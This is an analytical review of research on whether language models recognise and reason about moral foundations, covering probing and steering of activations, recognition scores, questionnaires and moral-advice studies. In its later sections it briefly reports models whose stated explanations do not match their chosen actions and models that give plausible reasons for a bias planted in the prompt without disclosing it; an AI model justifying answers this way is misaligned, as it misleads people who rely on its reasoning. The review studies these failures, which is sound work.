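Some researchers attribute low recognition scores to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next word of general text, mostly from the web. They argue that this teaches it little about the difference between moral foundations such as loyalty and authority, so it will recognise them poorly until someone trains it to do so.

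*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* comes close to claiming that general pretraining leaves models weak at moral distinctions. Skorski and Landowska found that models gave more labels when prompted to, and concluded that language models "inherently under-detect moral content" and lack a nuanced understanding of how foundations overlap. They inferred this from the scores, without examining how the models learned.

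A language model learns what words mean from the words that tend to appear around them. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that moral meaning depends on context that the words leave out. In the paper's data, the authority label applies both to kicking a child out of his birthday party and to not telling your mother that you smoke weed. These situations share almost no vocabulary, so a model that groups texts by similar wording has no basis for putting them together. Liu and colleagues call this mismatch the "pragmatic dilemma".

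Skorski and Landowska recommend fine-tuning as the remedy, but Liu and colleagues think that a fine-tuned model also works only on texts that resemble its training examples.

The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. General text contains little that names moral concerns or tells them apart.
2. Predicting the next word does not reward a model for telling them apart.
3. The text over-represents some cultures, which skews whatever the model does learn.
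4. Models therefore recognise moral foundations poorly unless someone trains them for it.

### The evidence for each premise

Atari and colleagues found moral content in only 2.2% of Facebook posts. But at that rate, a trillion words of pretraining text would include about 22 billion words of moral content, far more than all the labelled collections combined. Web text also includes explicit discussion of moral foundations theory.

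Models also seem to have learned how people use the foundations in arguments. Guo, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content*, gave eight models 2,140 social media posts containing implicit sexism. They asked each model to argue, in terms of moral foundations, both that a post was sexist and that it wasn't. The more capable models mostly appealed to care and equality when criticising the posts, and to more traditional values when defending them. Human evaluators rated at least 71% of each model's arguments as very relevant, on both sides. The prompts named the foundations and most of the models had been through instruction tuning, so the study can't isolate what pretraining contributed. But a model that had learned only a general sense of approval and disapproval would have had no basis for matching different foundations to the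 two sides.

Moral distinctions often help with prediction, which the second premise doesn't account for. Suppose a text describes a head cheerleader booing her own school's team, and then reports what her friends called her. The next word is more likely to be "traitor" than "thief". A model that can tell betrayal from cheating will predict such words better, so pretraining rewards learning the distinction, though only on a small share of words.

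Liu and colleagues tested their argument by fine-tuning BERT on 7,500 examples from Social Chemistry 101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus. BERT fitted the training labels for rules of thumb almost perfectly but did much worse on new examples. As they increased the training set from 1,000 to 210,000 examples, accuracy on new texts stayed flat for Social Chemistry and rose only slightly for the Moral Integrity Corpus. On a sentiment task, where the model decides whether a text is positive or negative, accuracy kept rising towards 1.

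Noisy labels would produce the same pattern. If one yes-or-no label in five is effectively arbitrary, BERT can memorise the arbitrary labels in its training set but can predict those in new texts no better than chance. It would get about half of them right, so its accuracy would level off at about 90% however much data it gets. People agree much more about whether a review is favourable than about whether throwing a child out of his own party is a matter of authority.

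Liu and colleagues also looked for the training examples that best supported each of a model's answers, using the similarity of the model's internal numbers. They argue that if the pragmatic dilemma had disappeared, the ten most supportive examples would all share the test case's foundation. But on the sentiment task, only half of the ten shared the test case's sentiment, about the same as chance. The model had learned that task well, so this measure can't show that a model has failed to learn moral foundations.

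The third premise is well supported, but it gives little support to the conclusion. For example, Cheng and Hale found that a fine-tuned Llama model overlooked distinctively Chinese values. But the Twitter and Reddit corpora are mostly in American English, and Americans labelled most of the tweets, so a model skewed towards American moral views should have an advantage on these corpora. Cultural skew can explain poor results on Chinese scenarios, but it doesn't explain why a model misses loyalty in tweets about an American election.

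### Three explanations of a low score

A model may score poorly because it lacks the distinction between texts that express a foundation and texts that don't. It may have the distinction but receive a prompt that fails to draw it out. Or it may draw the line in a different place from the annotators. These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Inside the model | With a better prompt | With other people's labels |
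|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the distinction | Texts with and without the foundation look alike | Misses fall only as fast as false positives rise | Scores stay low |
| Prompt fails to draw it out | The texts separate | The model tells them apart better | Scores stay low until the prompt changes |
| Draws the line elsewhere | The texts separate, but not where the labels do | Little changes | Scores rise with some annotators |

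A prompt can also just make a model readier to say yes. A measure called d′ ("d-prime") helps to distinguish this from a real improvement:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A model that guesses has a d′ of 0, whatever share of texts it labels. If a model starts to label more texts without getting better at telling them apart, d′ stays roughly constant.

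We can calculate d′ from Skorski and Landowska's results. For loyalty on Reddit, their longer prompt raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's recall from 42% to 74% and its false positives from 9% to 35%. Its d′ went from 1.12 to 1.05, so the model had some grasp of the distinction under both prompts, and the longer one only lowered its cut-off for labelling a text as loyalty. For loyalty on Twitter, GPT-4o-mini's recall rose from 12% to 27% while its false positives fell from 9% to 8%, and its d′ rose from 0.14 to 0.82. A researcher who used only the shorter prompt would have concluded that GPT-4o-mini could barely detect loyalty. Longer instructions are unlikely to have taught it the concept, so the second explanation fits better.

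The results also depend on the choice of labels. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, where the models' own answers helped to determine the correct labels, the models' miss rate was lower than the annotators' by 34.5 percentage points for loyalty, 34.0 for sanctity, 35.6 for authority and 24.2 for fairness, the smallest margin. If pretraining had left models especially weak on loyalty and sanctity, the margins for those two foundations should have been the smallest.

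These comparisons use only the models' answers. With open models, researchers can also examine the internal activations to check whether the distinction is there before any prompting.

### Directions computed from vignettes

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined seven pairs of open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model, which had only been pretrained, and a version that had also been through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. If moral distinctions came from post-training, the base models should lack them.

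An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for a token, and we can think of it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for texts about care tend to lie to one side of the points for other texts, the line from one group to the other is a direction for care.

To find these directions, Yu and colleagues started from Clifford's vignettes and used GPT-5 mini to expand them to more than 200 per foundation. They also made a comparison set of vignettes about behaviour that breaks a social convention without being immoral. For each layer, they took the activation h at the last token of every vignette and computed

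v = mean(h for care vignettes) − mean(h for convention vignettes)

They then scaled v to a length of 1 and repeated the calculation for the other foundations. To test a direction, they fed the model comments from the Reddit corpus and gave each comment the score

s = v · h

which measures how far the comment's activation lies along the direction. The Reddit labels played no part in computing v. If the direction captures care, comments that people labelled as care should score higher than non-moral comments. Yu and colleagues kept only comments with a single, high-confidence label, which makes the test easier.

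Yu and colleagues could separate all five foundations from non-moral text in all seven base models, with AUCs above 0.55 in every case, where guessing would give 0.5. This is good evidence that pretraining alone gives models some information about each foundation, but the separation was weak. Authority was the easiest to separate, with a median AUC of 0.61, and loyalty was the hardest, with a median of 0.56. In a typical base model, then, a loyalty comment scored higher than a non-moral one only 56% of the time.

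Yu and colleagues also picked the best layer for each result after seeing the Reddit scores, and considered only layers where the labelled comments scored higher than the non-moral ones. This restriction makes an AUC below 0.5 very unlikely. In the base version of the smaller Llama model, the non-moral comments scored higher in 33% of layers, averaged over the foundations.

However, a single direction probably understates what a model has learned. When Chen and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B directly about the Reddit comments, its AUCs were between 0.67 and 0.73. The directions came from tidy one-sentence descriptions of bad behaviour, and a Reddit comment may express loyalty in a way that none of those descriptions do.

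Post-training had mixed effects. It made care easier to separate in the smaller Llama model and sanctity easier to separate in Mistral, but it made all five foundations harder to separate in the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Separation changed little in the larger Llama model, although both Llama models had far fewer layers with the order reversed after post-training. Post-training therefore seems to adjust distinctions that pretraining has already produced.

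However, a model with only a general sense that a text is moral could pass the main test for all five foundations, because the test compares each foundation with non-moral text and not with the other foundations. Yu and colleagues therefore also computed directions between pairs of foundations and measured how far apart the two sets of comments lay, in units of the spread within each set. In the post-trained version of the smaller Llama model, sanctity and authority were 0.82 apart, but loyalty and authority were only 0.07 apart. Loyalty and authority were close in all 14 models, between 0.06 and 0.27 apart. This is the best evidence here that models lack a moral distinction, though it covers only one pair of foundations and one simple way of looking for the difference.

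### Linear probes

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used linear probes to study three small base models from the OLMo family. A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations while the model stays fixed. It computes w · h + b, where h is the vector of activations, and outputs yes if the result is above zero. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Scaling w to a length of 1 gives a direction.

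Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes at each layer, one for each of the five foundations and one for liberty. Each probe learned from 32 pairs of sentences, and each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. All six probes reached perfect accuracy at some layer. But the test sets had only 16 sentences per foundation, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentences on request, so this mostly shows that clear examples are easy to classify.

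The angles between the six directions are more informative. Two directions have a cosine similarity of 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarities would all be close to 1 if the model had only a general moral detector, and close to 0 if it treated the foundations as unrelated. In the smallest model, the average similarity was 0.26, so the directions overlapped but were mostly distinct.

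Some overlap could come from comparing charged sentences with bland ones. To check this, Reblitz-Richardson trained six more probes in the same way on non-moral features such as tense, topic and sentiment. Their average similarity was 0.013, so the overlap among the moral directions isn't a general effect of the method. The overlap could still reflect emotion, because moral sentences tend to be more emotional than their neutral partners. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this but did not test emotional, non-moral sentences.

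The most direct evidence on the second premise comes from 37 saved copies of the smallest model, made during the early part of its pretraining:

| Training step | Average probe accuracy | Average similarity of directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| 36,000 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.29 |

Before pretraining, the probes did no better than chance. After 5,000 steps of next-word prediction, they classified these simple sentences correctly almost every time. The directions then slowly moved apart while accuracy stayed the same. Next-word prediction therefore produces information that separates the foundations from neutral text, and it does so early in training.

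It is less clear how well the directions represent the foundations themselves. Reblitz-Richardson computed a second set of directions from 30 of Clifford's vignettes and compared them with those from the generated sentences. For each foundation, the similarity between the two directions was positive but low, ranging from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. The comparison did not include pairs of different foundations, such as care and fairness, so the similarity could come entirely from the general moral component that all the directions share.

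Moral sentences did not differ mainly by foundation inside the model, either. When a program grouped the activations without seeing any labels, the groups barely matched the foundations, with agreement of at most 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A probe can find a distinction even when it accounts for very little of the variation in a model's activations.

### Where the two studies agree

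| | Yu and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 14, half of them base models | 3 base models |
| Source of directions | over 200 vignettes per foundation | 32 sentence pairs per foundation |
| Test texts | Reddit comments | generated sentences |
| Separation from non-moral text | median AUC of 0.56 to 0.61 in base models | near-perfect accuracy |
| Individualizing and binding groups | not found | not found |

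Both studies find that base models already separate each foundation from non-moral text. The models do this much better in one study than in the other, probably mostly because the test texts differ. Real comments are much messier than sentences written to illustrate one foundation.

Neither study finds the individualizing and binding clusters. In 12 of Yu and colleagues' 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and sanctity stood apart from the other foundations. Reblitz-Richardson tested for the clusters statistically, but the test could not have given a significant result. Six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The missing clusters are also weak evidence about whether models can recognise the foundations, because a person can value loyalty and authority together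 and still tell them apart.

The studies seem to disagree about sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson reports that care and sanctity often fall into the same group and suggests that both are about protecting something vulnerable. But in all three similarity tables in the paper, care and sanctity are less similar than the average pair. They probably end up together because both are far from a tighter group of loyalty, authority and liberty. That fits Yu and colleagues' finding that care and sanctity are relatively isolated while loyalty and authority are close together.

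The second premise is therefore wrong as a general statement, and the conclusion that depends on it is too broad. Pretraining may still leave models with only a weak distinction between loyalty and authority. The evidence comes from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so it may not apply to the strongest models of 2026. Greater size alone may not make moral distinctions clearer, since the larger Qwen2.5 models had less consistent directions than the smallest one.

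### Readable information and steering

A probe is a separate classifier trained on a model's activations. It can show that information is present in them, but the model may not use that information. Suppose a layer's activations reveal whether a sentence mentions the police. A probe trained on authority labels could do quite well by relying on that clue, even if the later layers didn't use it when the model answered a question about authority.

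To find out, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction at one layer while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

For example, a positive α pushes the activation towards care, and a negative α pushes it away. Ablation instead removes the activation's component along the direction.

Yu and colleagues steered all 14 models while the models answered Atari and colleagues' moral questionnaire. They varied the steering strength up to a fifth of the layer's typical activation size, which left performance on a general knowledge test mostly intact. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose and fell almost linearly with the steering strength.

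Some of these steering effects were tiny. The reported slope for the base version of Mistral was 0.13, so the strongest steering moved its answers by less than 0.03 points on a five-point scale. After post-training, the slope was 2.62, and the strongest steering moved answers by about half a point. But in the Qwen models, post-training made steering less effective.

The main experiment also doesn't establish what the directions do. Yu and colleagues scored only the part of the questionnaire that matched the direction, so a direction that made a model agree more with every statement would have passed the test. They report no results for a random direction of the same size.

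A second experiment partly deals with the problem of general agreement. Yu and colleagues steered the models along a direction from authority to care and gave them Schwartz's values questionnaire, whose scoring subtracts a respondent's general tendency to agree. Moral psychology predicts a change in six of the outcomes, and 64 of 84 results moved in the predicted direction, compared with about 42 expected by chance. But two of the six outcomes summarise others, so they overlap. Answers to a question about political ideology moved in the predicted direction in only 4 of the 14 models.

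Yu and colleagues also split the directions into narrower features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text, and steered with the ten best matches for each foundation. In 17 of 20 cases, this had a larger effect than the original direction. But some of the features have little to do with morality. The paper lists one under fairness that responds to text about the quality of research evidence, and one under authority that responds to job titles such as "assistant professor". They found no clear loyalty features in their search of 50,000 web documents, which they attribute to the small sample.

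Reblitz-Richardson found that removing a foundation's direction from the 7-billion-parameter model affected text about that foundation more than text about the others, and adding the direction had a similarly selective effect. But the largest effects required changes far outside the model's normal range, and this study did not test random directions for comparison either. Reblitz-Richardson calls the results preliminary.

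Neither team steered a model while it was labelling text, so we don't know whether these directions affect recognition. Researchers could test this directly by removing the loyalty direction while a model labels Reddit comments. If the model uses that direction, its d′ for loyalty should fall by more than its d′ for the other foundations, and by more than when researchers remove a random direction. Repeating the experiment with the authority direction would show whether the model relies on separate distinctions for loyalty and authority or on one for both.

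## What a recognition score shows about moral reasoning

Steering experiments of that kind could show how a model recognises loyalty, but not whether it values loyalty or would give sensible advice to someone deciding whether to report a relative to the police. Researchers who study recognition still often draw conclusions about moral reasoning. Skorski and Landowska drew two opposite conclusions about a month apart in the summer of 2025.

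### Five abilities

Consider again the post whose writer reports a cousin for insurance fraud and gets called a traitor. At least five different abilities could come into play:

| Ability | In this case | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | saying that the post expresses fairness and loyalty | comparison with annotators' labels |
| Holding moral preferences | generally giving loyalty more or less weight than fairness | questionnaires |
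| Judging | deciding whether it was right to report the cousin | verdicts on vignettes and dilemmas |
| Justifying | giving reasons that support the verdict | ratings of explanations or advice |
| Acting | refusing to help the cousin write the false claim | tasks in which the model does something |

Researchers don't always distinguish recognising moral content from reasoning about it. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a classification of language model skills, separates moral judgement from sticking to one's principles and from carrying out a decision under pressure. But its definition of judgement covers everything from detecting harm to reasoning through trade-offs, so a labelling test and a test of difficult verdicts would count as measures of the same skill. The title of Bulla and colleagues' 2025 paper describes an assessment of "moral abilities", but they distinguish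 their subject, the moral content of sentences, from that of studies of whether an action is right.

Someone can recognise a moral code perfectly without sharing it. In the 1980s, Shweder and his colleagues found that many Brahmins in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar thought it seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish. An anthropologist who had lived there could label every local text on the subject correctly, predict what the neighbours would say about a new case and explain it in their terms, and still see nothing wrong with a widow eating fish.

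The second is a nurse who treats patients kindly, reports a colleague for falsifying records and can explain why. She may do badly if asked to label a hundred tweets with the five foundations, because she has never heard of sanctity as a moral category and labels a complaint about a filthy ward as care. We can infer very little about her conduct from her score.

Good judgement depends on a kind of recognition, noticing the facts that matter in a situation. A nurse, for example, couldn't behave well without noticing that a patient is in pain or that a record is false. The labelling task instead requires naming the concern that someone's words express.

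### From low scores to weak reasoning

*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* moves directly from labelling errors to "fundamental limitations" in moral reasoning, and warns about using models in chatbots, content moderation and decision aids. Trager and colleagues likewise present their labelling tests as an evaluation of moral reasoning. To get from the errors to the conclusion, the argument needs the following steps:

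1. The models' labels often differ from the annotators' labels.
2. When a model omits a label that the annotators gave, it has failed to notice the concern.
3. A model that fails to notice a concern when labelling will also overlook it when reasoning about a case.
4. The models therefore reason badly about cases that involve this concern.

The first step is true of the models and prompts that Skorski and Landowska tested. The second is doubtful, because a model can detect a hint of loyalty in a text and still classify the text as not expressing it. Many of the labels that the models omitted came from a single annotator, and the other annotators had omitted them too.

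The third step assumes that naming a concern is the same as noticing it. A labelling prompt calls for five yes-or-no answers, whereas a request for advice leaves room for several paragraphs about the people involved. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) tested something closer to noticing by having frontier models write rubrics, which list the considerations that a good analysis of a case should cover. The models' rubrics included 83% to 89% of the considerations in rubrics written by people. This is a recall figure, so a model could raise it by writing a longer list, and listing a consideration is easier than weighing it. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models reason badly because they don't notice what is at stake.

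The inference is stronger for a system that uses the labels to reach its verdict. MoralMachine's *Moral Pragmatics in Language Models* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 fine-tuned to judge replies in a conversation. Before giving a verdict, the model writes out the actions in the reply, their consequences, the foundations they engage, whether each foundation is upheld or violated, and the reply's attitude to the consequences. If the model misses loyalty at the third step, nothing prompts it to check at the fourth whether the reply violates loyalty.

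Even then, the verdict may not depend on the written steps. Another language model produced the training examples for the best version of the system, using the human foundation labels and the human verdicts. The fine-tuned model may therefore have learned to write steps that suit a verdict it would have given anyway. Researchers could check this by changing the foundation at the third step and seeing whether the verdict changes.

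### From high scores to moral understanding

*Beyond Human Judgment*, by contrast, presents its results as evidence of how well models understand moral values, because its models usually ranked in the top quarter of annotators. Skorski and Landowska assume, without stating it, that only something that understands moral concerns could label them so accurately.

The ranking is uncertain because the models' own answers helped determine which labels counted as correct. Even if the ranking is right, accurate labelling doesn't require much understanding. Nguyen and colleagues' simple word-based classifier, which doesn't understand suffering, was still fairly good at detecting the care foundation.

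Language models do more than count words. They also label unfamiliar kinds of text fairly well, and base models already contain information about each foundation. The more varied the texts a model labels well, the less likely it is to be relying on a shortcut. High scores are therefore good evidence that a model understands moral language, roughly as the anthropologist does, but not that it has good values or sound judgement.

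When people are good at recognising moral issues, we often infer that they also judge them well, and we are often right. A friend who is quick to spot a betrayal in a story has probably betrayed someone or been betrayed, and learned to recognise betrayal while learning to care about it. Models acquired their abilities differently, so researchers have to test whether recognition and judgement go together.

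If both inferences were sound, Claude Sonnet 4 would have fundamental limitations in moral reasoning (the July paper) and a better grasp of moral values than most annotators (the August paper).

### Models' own moral profiles

Questionnaires deal with preferences instead of recognition. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the standard 30-question Moral Foundations Questionnaire to four versions of GPT-3 and to PaLM, a Google model. They asked each question 50 times and kept the commonest answer. They then compared the model's five scores, each between 0 and 5, with the average scores of human groups and added up the five differences:

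| Model | Distance from online liberals | Distance from online conservatives | Closest of all nine groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Babbage | 6.87 | 3.23 | US conservatives (2.60) |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.10 | 4.77 | Korean conservatives (3.50) |
| GPT-3 DaVinci2 | 4.03 | 1.23 | online conservatives (1.23) |
| GPT-3 DaVinci3 | 4.03 | 2.77 | Korean moderates (1.82) |
| PaLM | 3.88 | 2.77 | Korean conservatives (0.90) |

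DaVinci2's foundation scores differed from those of online conservatives by an average of about a quarter of a point. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the training data may lean slightly conservative. But a model that gave much the same answer to every question would also resemble conservatives, because they weight the five foundations fairly evenly. DaVinci2 scored care and fairness highest, so its answers did depend on the questions, but a weak grasp of them would still have made its profile look more conservative.

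Abdulhai and colleagues also tested whether these preferences affect what a model does. For each foundation, they looked for a sentence that raised DaVinci2's score, put it in the prompt, and asked the model to donate to the charity Save the Children. The average donation was $145 with the loyalty sentence, $88 with the care sentence and $93 with no sentence. They conclude that differences in moral profile are associated with differences in behaviour.

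The loyalty sentence, however, was "You would sacrifice yourself for your country." It describes someone who gives things up for others, and that alone could explain a large donation. When the prompt described the model as politically conservative, the average donation fell to $24, because in most runs the model refused to give anything. Conservatives value loyalty more than liberals do, so if loyalty had caused the large donations, this prompt should have raised the average.

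Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 116 of Clifford's vignettes to 21 newer models from six companies, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 4, and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of the Americans in the original survey. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The gap was widest for loyalty.

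For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. Kirgis bases this on a plot that compresses each model's scores into two dimensions, and he calls the results preliminary. More capable models are also usually newer, so a change in training methods could be the cause. Being further from the average American of about 2015 isn't necessarily a fault.

Kirgis suggests that the loyalty vignettes often set loyalty against honesty, which companies train models to favour. In one vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. A model trained to favour honesty may rate this as only slightly wrong.

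Loyalty is also one of the foundations that models most often missed in the Twitter and Reddit corpora. Perhaps a model that gives loyalty little weight is less likely to recognise it in a text, and the same may be true of annotators. Researchers could test this by asking a model to label the same tweets twice, once as itself and once as a character who cares deeply about loyalty. If its d′ for loyalty stayed the same, its preferences would at most affect its cut-off for applying the label.

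The early models looked conservative and the later ones liberal. The models had changed, but so had the test, from a questionnaire to vignettes.

### Principles, verdicts and reasons

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024) gave both tests to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. (Gemini Pro and Llama 2 did not produce valid answers.) The questionnaire mostly covers principles, such as how relevant someone's suffering is to a moral judgement, while the vignettes describe particular acts. The principles the models endorsed were a poor guide to how severely they judged the acts. A model's answer about how much loyalty matters is therefore no substitute for its judgement of the cheerleader who boos her own team.

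The models may have had no single set of values for either test to reveal. This is at least as likely as what the word "hypocrite" suggests, that they hid their real values behind better ones. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, cites a study in which models changed their moral justifications to match the political identity mentioned in the prompt. It warns that test results don't necessarily imply stable moral beliefs.

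Models' priorities can also shift within a single story. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) puts models through dilemmas that become harder over five steps, and the models ranked some foundations higher or lower at the last step than at the first. The study used a language model to label the values in each dilemma. Twelve people checked the labels for 60 of the dilemmas and accepted 80.3% of those labels, although accepting a label is easier than choosing one independently. A language model can identify the values in a dilemma fairly well even though models don't rank those values consistently.

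Principled language is weak evidence of careful reasoning, because a model can learn it from the huge amount of principled writing in its training data. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the explanations of 13 models by Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Nearly all of them used the language of the two highest stages, which are based on rights and universal principles and which few people reach. Neither the model's size nor the prompt made much difference. Some models also gave explanations that didn't fit the actions they had chosen.

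People nevertheless like models' advice. The best-known comparisons use "The Ethicist", a column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers of *The New York Times*. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study in which GPT-4 answered 20 questions from the column after seeing one example of Appiah's style. The judges were 18 clergy and academics, 69 business students and 100 people recruited online, and they didn't know which answers were Appiah's and which were GPT-4's.

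In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023), the online group preferred GPT-4's answer in 311 of 517 choices, or 60%. The experts also preferred it, by 61 to 49, as did the students, by 135 to 128, but neither difference was statistically significant. (The paper gives the students' total as 251 choices, but these figures add up to 263.) The experts gave the advice an average usefulness rating of 4.94 out of 7.

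Scientific American reports a stronger result from a 2025 journal study by Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues. In the study, 900 online evaluators rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The researchers concluded that models had in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning.

These ratings measure how convincing readers find a justification. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues found that 299 American adults also rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above human ones. But a reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, points out that the human answers came from undergraduates and argues that GPT-4's writing style explains its advantage. That objection is weaker for the comparisons with Appiah, who writes for a living.

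Convincing advice can also rest on a poor judgement. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models favoured doing nothing even more than people do. Unlike people, the models were also biased towards one of the answers "yes" and "no", so rewording a question could change the advice. A reader who sees only one version of the question can't notice this.

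### Do the labels measure something real?

Some psychologists think that the five foundations aren't distinct. Kurt Gray, who also worked on the advice study, and Chelsea Schein argue that moral judgements all follow one template, in which someone intentionally harms a vulnerable victim. On this view, people who condemn an apparently harmless act still perceive a victim. For example, some of Shweder's critics pointed out that his respondents believed a widow who eats fish would offend her husband's spirit, so they may have been condemning a harm that outsiders don't believe in.

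In 2015, Gray and a colleague also argued that the usual sanctity scenarios are stranger and less serious than the harm scenarios, and that people may respond differently to them for that reason alone. Kirgis used one such scenario, about a man who has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it.

Defenders of the theory reply that a single template misses real differences. For example, Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe found in 2011 that an innocent intention does more to excuse an accidental poisoning than accidental incest. Brain imaging offers some support to both sides. According to the research that Yu and colleagues cite, different moral concerns activate overlapping brain areas, but the detailed patterns of activity differ.

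Questionnaire data support more than one moral dimension but don't clearly support five. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports that, among 1,282 Norwegians, care and fairness correlated at 0.61, and loyalty, authority and sanctity correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between the two clusters were only 0.08 to 0.37, which is hard to explain if every scale measures only a general sensitivity to harm.

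The correlations within each cluster may be higher than they look, because random error in the answers weakens them. The standard correction is

r(true) = r(observed) / √(α₁ × α₂)

where α₁ and α₂ are the reliabilities of the two scales. If both were 0.75, an observed correlation of 0.65 would imply a true one of 0.87. People who value loyalty would then nearly always value authority, and two broad concerns might describe the respondents almost as well as five.

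The separate directions that Yu and colleagues found inside language models are weak evidence for their argument that morality has several foundations rather than a single dimension of harm. The researchers computed the directions from vignettes written to illustrate one foundation each, so some separation was likely from the start. The models had also learned from people who already talk about loyalty and purity as different things, and Gray doesn't deny that people talk this way.

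The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues, who developed the theory of morality as cooperation, accept that there are several moral concerns but list different ones. They derive seven from the problems that cooperation solves: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting property. Curry objects that moral foundations theory has no foundation for family, bravery or property, and that sanctity doesn't correspond to any particular kind of cooperation. Defenders of moral foundations theory answer that its list was always provisional, and that researchers should judge it partly by what they can discover with it. They can also defend including sanctity, since people plainly do moralise food, sex and the body.

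These disputes affect what counts as an error. On tweets, all three models in *Beyond Human Judgment* had their highest false positive rates for care, between 28% and 36%. If Gray is right that people see harm in every moral violation, some of those false positives may have been correct. Under Curry's theory, a text about duty to one's parents would have its own category, so annotators would not have to choose between loyalty and authority.

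A recognition score can still be useful if the foundations aren't basic parts of the mind. People can sort films into comedies and thrillers without believing that these genres are natural categories. But the less the foundations correspond to how people think, the less we can learn about a model's grasp of morality from its skill at applying them.

The theory is also about intuitions, not the reasons people find for them afterwards. Suppose one person says that reporting the cousin was right because honest customers end up paying for fraud, and another says it was right because cheats never prosper. Both statements express fairness, so a model that gives them the same label has recognised the foundation correctly. But the label doesn't show that only the first statement offers much of an argument.

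In *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) found this confusion across the field. Of the 92 papers they surveyed on morality and language technology, 49 used moral foundations theory, while only 26 mentioned any ethical theory about what makes actions right. About two thirds didn't define their moral terms. They also warn against deriving what people ought to do from data about what people think.

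### Testing competence directly

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 try to test moral competence separately from moral performance. Performance means producing acceptable answers, while competence is the ability to reach them for the right reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces this distinction to a research plan by Haas and colleagues, who borrowed it from Noam Chomsky's work on language. Their main worry is the "facsimile problem", in which a model's answer may look like moral reasoning even though nothing like moral reasoning produced it. They also point out that a moral case usually involves many considerations, and that one model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints.

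One way to tell competence from a facsimile is to change a case and see whether the answer changes in the right way. These are some possible changes to the cousin's case:

| Change | What a competent judge should do |
|---|---|
| The cousin lives in a different town | give the same verdict for the same reasons |
| The insurer wrongly refused the cousin's last genuine claim | take this into account, whether or not the verdict changes |
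| The writer only suspects that the burglary was fake | ask what the evidence is |

Every version of the post would express fairness and loyalty, so a model could label them all correctly and still fail on each change.

*Discerning What Matters* (2025) criticises standard tests on similar grounds. The tests use tidy scenarios that point out the moral features, reward the expected verdict, and seldom check whether a model recognises when it needs more information. On ordinary vignettes, the models tested generally did better than people without training in ethics. But the paper concludes that such vignettes may greatly overestimate models, because they do not require models to pick out what matters from a lot of irrelevant detail. Labelling tests also fail to measure this skill, which the nurse has.

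Other tests examine the reasons a model gives. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* proposes pairs of dilemmas in which the most high-minded answer supports the wrong action, to see whether a model follows its reasoning or just its preferred style. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) examines whether a model's justification survives critical questions. This tests the quality of the argument but not whether the argument produced the verdict. The same paper cites earlier work in which researchers planted a bias in the prompt, and the models gave plausible reasons for the biased answer without mentioning the bias.

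A test of moral reasoning needn't use human answers as the standard. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes checking structural conditions that any coherent set of values should meet, before deciding which values a model ought to have. This avoids treating the average opinion as correct, but a model with consistently terrible values might pass the test.

Researchers have not yet reached much agreement on what moral competence includes. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025), in *Crocodile Tears*, divide it into expertise, sensitivity, coherence and transparency. Recognising moral foundations would at best be a small part of sensitivity. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* finds that benchmarks reach different conclusions about what models can do because they define competence differently.

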